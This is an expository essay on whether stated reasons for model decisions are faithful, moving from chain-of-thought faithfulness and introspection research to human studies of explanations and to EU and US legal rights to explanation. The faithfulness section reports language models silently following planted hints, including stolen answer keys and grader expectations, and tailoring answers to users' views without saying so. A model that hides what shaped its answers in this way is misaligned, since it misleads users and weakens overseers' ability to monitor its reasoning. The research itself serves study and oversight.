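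Even when experts can give reasons, fitting a statistical model to their judgments may be a better way to find out how they decide. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg used regression to estimate how much weight each clinician gave to each of 11 test scales. On new patients, the resulting simple formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because a formula, unlike a person, always gives the same answer to the same case.

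### Reasoning that a language model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A model produces text one token at a time, and the text it has already written becomes part of its input for the next token, so it can use the chain as working memory. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add the two. But a model that already had the answer could write the same lines without using them to reach it.

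*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents these possibilities as two paths. In a faithful chain, the prompt affects the reasoning and the reasoning affects the answer (P → C → A). In an unfaithful one, the prompt can also affect the answer directly (P → A). Researchers can tell the paths apart by editing the chain. If changing 340 to 350 changes the answer from 408 to 418, the model was using that line. If the answer is still 408, the model either corrected the mistake or got the answer some other way.

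In experiments of this kind on Claude models, the effect of the chain of thought varied greatly from task to task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews later work, which suggests that chains tend to be faithful when a model couldn't do the task without them. On other tasks, a model may keep writing long after it has reached an answer. The chain is therefore more trustworthy on problems that are hard for the model than on easy ones.

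Tampering with a chain of thought can show that it affects the answer, but can't reveal what it leaves out. To find omissions, researchers add a known influence to the question and check whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models often followed the suggestion without mentioning it in their reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

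In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated this experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. The table gives the rates for the five text hints, measured by two methods. For one, Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale words and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

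| Hint | Answers changed, out of 5,976 | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
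| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A model can mention the professor and then present the answer as if it had reached it independently, which probably explains much of the gap in the second row. The measured rate therefore depends as much on what counts as an admission as on which model is tested. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice the earlier figure, and Young thinks blunter hints are part of the reason. Some answers may also have changed by chance when a model was unsure between two options. These chance changes would lower the measured rate most for hints with little effect, such as the one in the first row.

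Users often see only the final answer. A rougher word search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suspects that models suppress mention of the hint, though a short answer would omit most of the reasoning anyway.

In practice, influences are usually less obvious than a stolen answer key. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, evidence of a user's views before asking about a related issue. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's views. It arrived either in the user's message or through a software tool. Gema and colleagues then measured

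hidden adoption = share of answers that follow the user's view × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision to do so)

Hidden adoption is the share of all answers that follow the user's view without saying so. If half of the answers follow the user's view and 40% of those say so, hidden adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. All 15 models disclosed that they were following the user's view less often when they had to infer it, and less often when it came through a tool than through a message. Hidden adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools than for messages. Part of this gap may be coincidence, because each issue had only two sides and a model that ignored the evidence could still match the user's view. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the evidence.

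GPT-5.6-Luna, when asked to detect whether a model had tailored its answer, reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73. Reading the model's chain of thought as well as its answer raised the AUC by less than 0.02. Instructing the models to state how each source had shaped the answer narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models, but in four of those, mostly because hidden adoption rose for messages.

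Chains of thought can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a cue in the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites a study in which leading models sometimes answered "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", each time with supporting reasoning, so at least one of the arguments must be flawed. A likely cause is a general tendency to say yes, which a reader could not detect from either chain alone.

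### Whether a model knows its own rule

A model can report that it used a hint just by mentioning text in its prompt. Describing how it makes decisions is harder. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can report more about itself than an outsider could learn, much as the study of the Updike extract did with people. They trained one model to predict facts about its own answers, such as whether a number it would give is even, and a second model to predict the same facts about the first model's answers. On new types of question, Llama 3 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model.

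The advantage disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a long story. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also questions the comparison, because differences in training may make each model a poor predictor of the other. Predicting an answer also doesn't require knowing the reason for it. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may compute its answer internally and then report a fact about it. A person could predict their own choice of stockings this way without knowing that position affected it.

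In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked about the reasons themselves. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 fictional shoppers. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two apartments that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each shopper had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute and picked the option with the higher weighted sum. The training data included 50 choices per shopper but not the weights.

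The researchers used regression to estimate the weights the models had learned from their later choices, as Goldberg had done with the clinicians. They then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. The correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which had not been trained on the choices, so the reports reflected more than common sense about what shoppers like. Training the models to report the correct weights for half of the shoppers raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

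These results are impressive for self-knowledge but modest for an audit. If the weights followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that the model got the direction of an attribute's effect right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At 0.74, it would be right about 77% of the time. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. The training that taught a model to prefer high ceilings might also have taught it to say that it does, without any introspection.

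In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of activations that a word such as "dust" produced in a Claude model, added that pattern while the model was answering, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the most effective settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. It had to report the injection before using the word, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Most failures were simple denials. In one of these, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model said it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm.

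Another of Lindsey's experiments closely resembles the swapped photographs. Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intentional when Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations. The model was therefore checking the word against a record of its own state, which most people did not do with the photographs. But altering that record could also make the model claim an intention it never had.

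Later experiments have made it less likely that these reports are a purely verbal trick. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept into a model during one turn of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the text was identical with and without the injection. Injected concepts shifted the responses by 21.1 percentage points on average, while equally strong random noise shifted them by only 0.24. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where in the text it locates the injection. The ability is still disputed. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites one paper that calls this kind of introspection "content-agnostic" and another that offers "a reality check". Even if models can notice a planted concept, that does not show they can tell which of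 a thousand weak features decided a prediction.

### Good reasons and operative reasons

Few of these experiments test both whether a reason is good and whether it is operative.

| Experiment | Was the reason good? | Was it operative? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical stockings | No, since no pair was better than another | Incomplete at best, since nobody mentioned position |
| Word pairs | Often, since Tide may well have been the best-known brand | Incomplete for about half of those who gave the expected answer |
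| Swapped photographs | A matter of taste | Not if it cited the rejected face |
| The nurses' cues | Yes, and nurses at a second hospital confirmed them | Not tested directly |
| Tampering with a chain of thought | Not tested | Tests whether the written steps affect the answer |
| Hints towards a wrong answer | No, since it supports a wrong answer | Tests only whether the chain admits the planted cause |
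| The user's views | No agreed standard | Tests only whether the chain states the decision to follow them |
| The shoppers' weights | Not tested, since the weights were random | Partly, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.75 |

Readers who know the subject have some protection from an unfaithful chain of thought. Young's hints all pointed to wrong answers, so an expert could find the flaw in the argument without knowing about the hint. On political questions like those in the study by Gema and colleagues, however, a model can usually find a respectable argument for either side, so checking the argument doesn't show why the model chose that side.

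The operative reason matters less the more fully the stated reason supports the conclusion. A valid proof is valid however its author came up with it, but the reason stated for a medical forecast rarely justifies the exact number. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of dying at 60% and cites his age and fast breathing, but a scorecard based on those two facts gives only 15%. A doctor can rely on the 15% without knowing anything about the model. The other 45 percentage points come from something unstated, which could be a subtle sign of disease in the X-ray or the style of the marker in its corner. To rely on the full 60%, the doctor needs either the operative reason or evidence that the model has been accurate in hospitals like hers.

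## What people do with reasons, and what they are owed

Knowing the operative reason for the 60% forecast would help the doctor only if she could recognise a bad reason and then disregard the forecast. To test whether people do this, researchers have shown them a model's predictions, some of them badly wrong, with and without reasons.

### A visible formula and an apartment with three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people online to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000 in the New York versions. Some people also saw the model's formula, which used either two features or eight. The two-feature formula added $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom.

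People who saw this short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. The table shows how much less people corrected that price when they could see the formula. The differences are in standard deviations, estimated from the published test statistics.

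| Experiment | People compared | Reduction in correction |
|---|---|---|
| New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| Prices scaled down to typical American levels | 598 | 0.34 |
| People first wrote down their own estimate | 802 | 0.01 |
| Short formula or black box, no warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| Short formula or black box, with a warning that the apartment was unusual | 403 | 0.00 |

The differences are modest, but in three of the five comparisons the formula made people worse at correcting the mistake. Anyone who read "$350,000 per bathroom" had enough information to spot the problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. This fits the last row, where a plain warning removed the difference. The participants were not property experts, though, and all the experiments used one kind of model and one task.

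### Agreeing with right and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested post-hoc explanations on 1,626 online workers. The workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. Everyone with AI help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument about the logic question.

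On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME's highlights reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions they lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews they raised it by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes themselves.

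Weak explanations were probably not the main problem, because highlights chosen by a person did no better than the AI's. Showing people the case for the second-best answer as well made them less likely to follow the AI when it was unsure, but not significantly more accurate.

Earlier studies had often found that explanations helped. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in those studies the AI alone was more accurate than people using its advice, so people gained by agreeing with it more often. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy and the AI with 87%. Suppose an explanation persuades people to accept the AI's answer in one extra disagreement out of ten, regardless of who is right. Their accuracy rises by a tenth of the gap between them and the AI, or 3.6 points. On the beer reviews, where people and the AI were almost equally accurate, it would rise by only 0.2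 points. An explanation that is merely persuasive can therefore look useful whenever the AI is much more accurate than the person.

### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether explanations protect against a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the failure. They assessed two patients without AI, then three with predictions from a normal model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half the participants also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

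| AI predictions shown | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Normal model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

When the model was biased, the heat maps improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a 7.2-point gain would leave them less accurate than they were without AI. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had the medical knowledge to reject such a reason, but a coloured patch over the chest doesn't identify bone density as the cause, and a high pneumonia score for one 84-year-old looks plausible.

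More recent evidence on heat maps is similar. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a SmoothGrad map raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. In another, 118 people without medical expertise understood counterfactual images better than LIME's maps and trusted them more, but trust is useful only if people withhold it when the model is wrong.

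Written reasoning may help doctors more. A preregistered trial, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 physicians to four groups: no AI, a language model's standard answer, a list of alternative diagnoses from the model, or a diagnosis with a chain of thought. Its 2025 preprint reported that physicians who read the chain of thought were about 12 points more accurate than those without AI and about 7 points more accurate than those who got the standard answer. A chain of thought can mention a finding for the doctor to look for in the scan, which a heat map can't do. But that group had only 23 physicians, and its higher average could also result from greater trust in a model that was usually right.

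A trial has to include bad advice to separate the two effects. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers gave participants only correct advice. In such a trial, an explanation that made people accept all advice would produce a perfect result.

### Hundreds of experiments together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either figure, and the researchers suggested that the field focus less on them.

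Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Overall, people working with AI again did better than people alone (a gain of 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (a loss of 0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). The researchers report no such link for the stricter comparison, and they warn that experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways.

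One would expect this if explanations mainly persuade people. In both the new data and the old, AI helped people most when it was better at the task than they were, which is also when agreeing with it more often improves results. Perhaps written explanations from newer models also contain better reasons, but the averages can't separate the two effects. Dividing the work, for example by giving people and AI different parts of a task, was associated with better results on both measures.

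### What developers can do with a reason

People in these experiments saw one prediction at a time and usually decided quickly. Bansal and colleagues' workers took about 17 seconds per review. A developer, by contrast, can study the whole model, run it on thousands of cases, change it and measure the result. If a model raises the pneumonia score of everyone over 80, a developer who plots the score against age will see a jump at 80, while a doctor with one elderly patient is unlikely to notice.

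Although the number in the formula did not help the participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from it that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they designed the apartment with three. They remark that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box.

Rudin's work on manhole fires in New York is the best-known practical example. The electricity company needed to know which manholes to inspect first. The engineers who found the errors in its records could compare the whole model with what they knew about the network, and they didn't have to decide about a particular manhole within seconds. The team could also check each suggestion by measuring the model's accuracy again. A mistaken suggestion wasted some work, whereas a clinician who trusts a mistaken explanation may treat the wrong disease.

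The manhole project had no comparison group, so nobody knows how well the same engineers would have done with a black box and post-hoc explanations. Expertise in machine learning does not ensure that people understand explanations. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about two common tools, one for additive models and one based on SHAP. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. The New York engineers had detailed knowledge of the things their data described, which these data scientists often lacked.

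### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

If readers often fail to use reasons, perhaps medicine should demand good tests instead. The philosopher Alex John London defends roughly this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that doctors were right to use these drugs because the evidence showed they worked. Theories about disease are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible mechanism can be a worse guide than a careful trial.

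A heart drug trial supports the point. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack signal a higher risk of death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The reason was clear, and the drugs did suppress them. But when researchers randomly gave such patients one of two of these drugs or a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients who took a drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo (Echt et al., 1991).

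The analogy has a weak point, though. A randomised trial tests what happens when doctors use a treatment, while a held-out test shows only whether a model predicts old records. The asthma pattern shows how much that difference can matter. Aspirin also works in much the same way in every hospital, unlike a network that recognises the hospital's X-ray machine. London largely allows for this, because he would restrict each model to the specific task on which it has been shown to be reliable. His argument therefore supports the few opaque models that have passed trials in real use.

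Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) develop the position further in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* They hold that a doctor can be justified in believing a model's output if the process that produced it is reliable, even if nobody can follow the process. Evidence of reliability can come from checks of the software, tests of whether results survive changes in the assumptions, the model's record in use, and expert knowledge. Because expert knowledge counts as evidence, reasons still have a role in assessing the model as a whole, but the doctor doesn't need a reason for each prediction.

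They also separate believing a prediction from acting on it. A reliable forecast that a patient will probably die within a year doesn't settle whether to offer surgery, which also depends on what the patient wants. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't address people who object that the prediction about them is wrong.

### Contesting a decision

Rudin describes the case of Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York with a nearly perfect record. The parole board denied him parole after someone miscalculated his COMPAS score, and he had little opportunity to argue or even find out how the program had produced the score. If such a program were right about 95% of prisoners, a parole board might have good reason to use it, but that accuracy wouldn't help a prisoner show that he is one of the other 5%.

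The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that when institutions make decisions about people, those people need explanations to look after their own interests, including how to get a better result next time and how to object to a mistake or an unfair rule. This argument doesn't depend on whether explanations make predictions more accurate, so the disappointing experiments don't refute it. An applicant also differs from the clinicians in those experiments because she knows her own income and debts and has a strong motive to find any mistake.

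What a loan applicant needs depends on her objection to the decision. If she thinks an entry is wrong, she needs to see the data and have the lender run the model again with the correct value, which works even if the model is completely opaque. If she thinks the lender shouldn't consider her postcode, she needs to know whether the model uses it, directly or through a proxy. If she accepts the rule but thinks her case is an exception, she also needs to know why the feature is supposed to matter. Someone who missed payments during a stay in hospital can argue that they are weak evidence about her future only if she knows that missed payments counted against her.

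People cannot raise most of these objections when the features are opaque. They cannot dispute the texture of an X-ray the way they can correct a wrong income. The thousand weak features would cause a similar problem even if each had a name. Suppose a lender used them to separate good borrowers from bad, and the groups' average totals were 100 apart. A typical refused applicant would then be 50 below the cut-off. To reverse the decision by changing one feature, she would have to raise it by 50 standard deviations. She could instead raise all thousand by 0.05 standard deviations each, but that advice would be of little use to her.

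An institution may also have an interest in choosing a convenient explanation. This is the main argument of *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, the source of the example about age and smoking. Explanation methods often disagree, and the person who receives an explanation usually can't check it, so a lender could pick whichever version made a suspicious feature look least important. Giving an independent examiner access to the model would be a better safeguard than a longer explanation.

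In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a defendant's COMPAS risk score at sentencing, although the company that developed it kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the program's limits and ruled that the score must not determine the sentence.

### The European ruling on credit scores

European law gives people more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. CK asked for the information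 the GDPR entitled her to.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on the case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company's main duty is to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The court derived this right to an explanation partly from the right to contest an automated decision. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that if the result CK was given differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had actually produced, the company had to explain the difference too.

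A company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The right to an explanation covers decisions made solely by automated means, but under an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

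Some post-hoc explanations should satisfy this ruling. A counterfactual is the best candidate, because the company obtains it by running the real model on changed data, and the court described something very similar. The company still has to tell the person which data the model used, but a single counterfactual might mention only one item.

Attributions are riskier. If SHAP assigned importance to a feature the model didn't use, as with urea and creatinine, a notice based on it would be wrong about which data mattered. As the example of the two credit models showed, the notice also wouldn't tell an applicant how much the result would have changed with different data. A simpler model that imitates the real one describes a procedure the company did not apply. Under the court's wording, an explanation based on the simpler model could be acceptable only if the company had checked that it matched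 the real model for the person concerned.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on AI, even when a person makes the final choice. People affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they believe have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

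Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use. Annex III also includes some uses in policing, courts and emergency triage. But many medical AI systems are high-risk because they are medical devices, and Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only for that reason. Someone refused a small loan therefore has a right to an explanation under this article, but a patient with a worrying score from an X-ray network may not.

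The date from which people can use the right is less clear than it should be. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, the EU postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain some of the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III (Council of the European Union, 2026). Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it still applies from 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes. A lender could argue that no system formally counts as high-risk until December 2027, which would leave the right without effect until then.

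Article 86 appears to demand less detail about the model than the ruling on credit scores does. A bank could explain that a loan officer saw a risk score of 70%, that scores above 60% normally lead to a refusal, and that recent missed payments were the main factor. A post-hoc method could identify the main factor, but an explanation that named the wrong one would hardly be meaningful, even if it was clear.

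### American rules on refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and "you did not reach the required score" is not enough. The official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can just write "length of residence".

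The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a points score, and allows others that give similar results. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 600:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 150 | 200 | 50 |
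| Income | 110 | 120 | 10 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 130 | 135 | 5 |
| Recent applications for credit | 150 | 145 | None |
| Total | 540 | 600 | 60 |

The main reason is length of credit history, followed by income. The other method compares the applicant with the average of all applicants. For an additive model, these comparisons use the same points that produced the decision. SHAP extends this method to black-box models, and lenders can use it if the result is accurate. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. It said that lenders must be able to check the approximation and that this may be impossible with less interpretable models. The agency withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and the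 regulation, which make no exception for complex models.

A notice can meet the American standard and still mislead an applicant about what to do. Suppose an applicant has neither a high income nor a long job tenure, and so misses the 10 points that the credit model adds only for having both. Her notice could accurately list "income" and "length of employment" as reasons. If she then finds a better-paid job, her score won't change, because she still lacks the tenure. A counterfactual of the kind the European court described would have shown her that she needed both.

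The lender with a thousand weak features would find it hard to comply at all. A typical refused applicant falls 50 points short of the midpoint between good and bad borrowers, and her four worst features account for only about 12 of those points. The lender could truthfully list those four, but if she raised them all to the midpoint, it would still refuse her.
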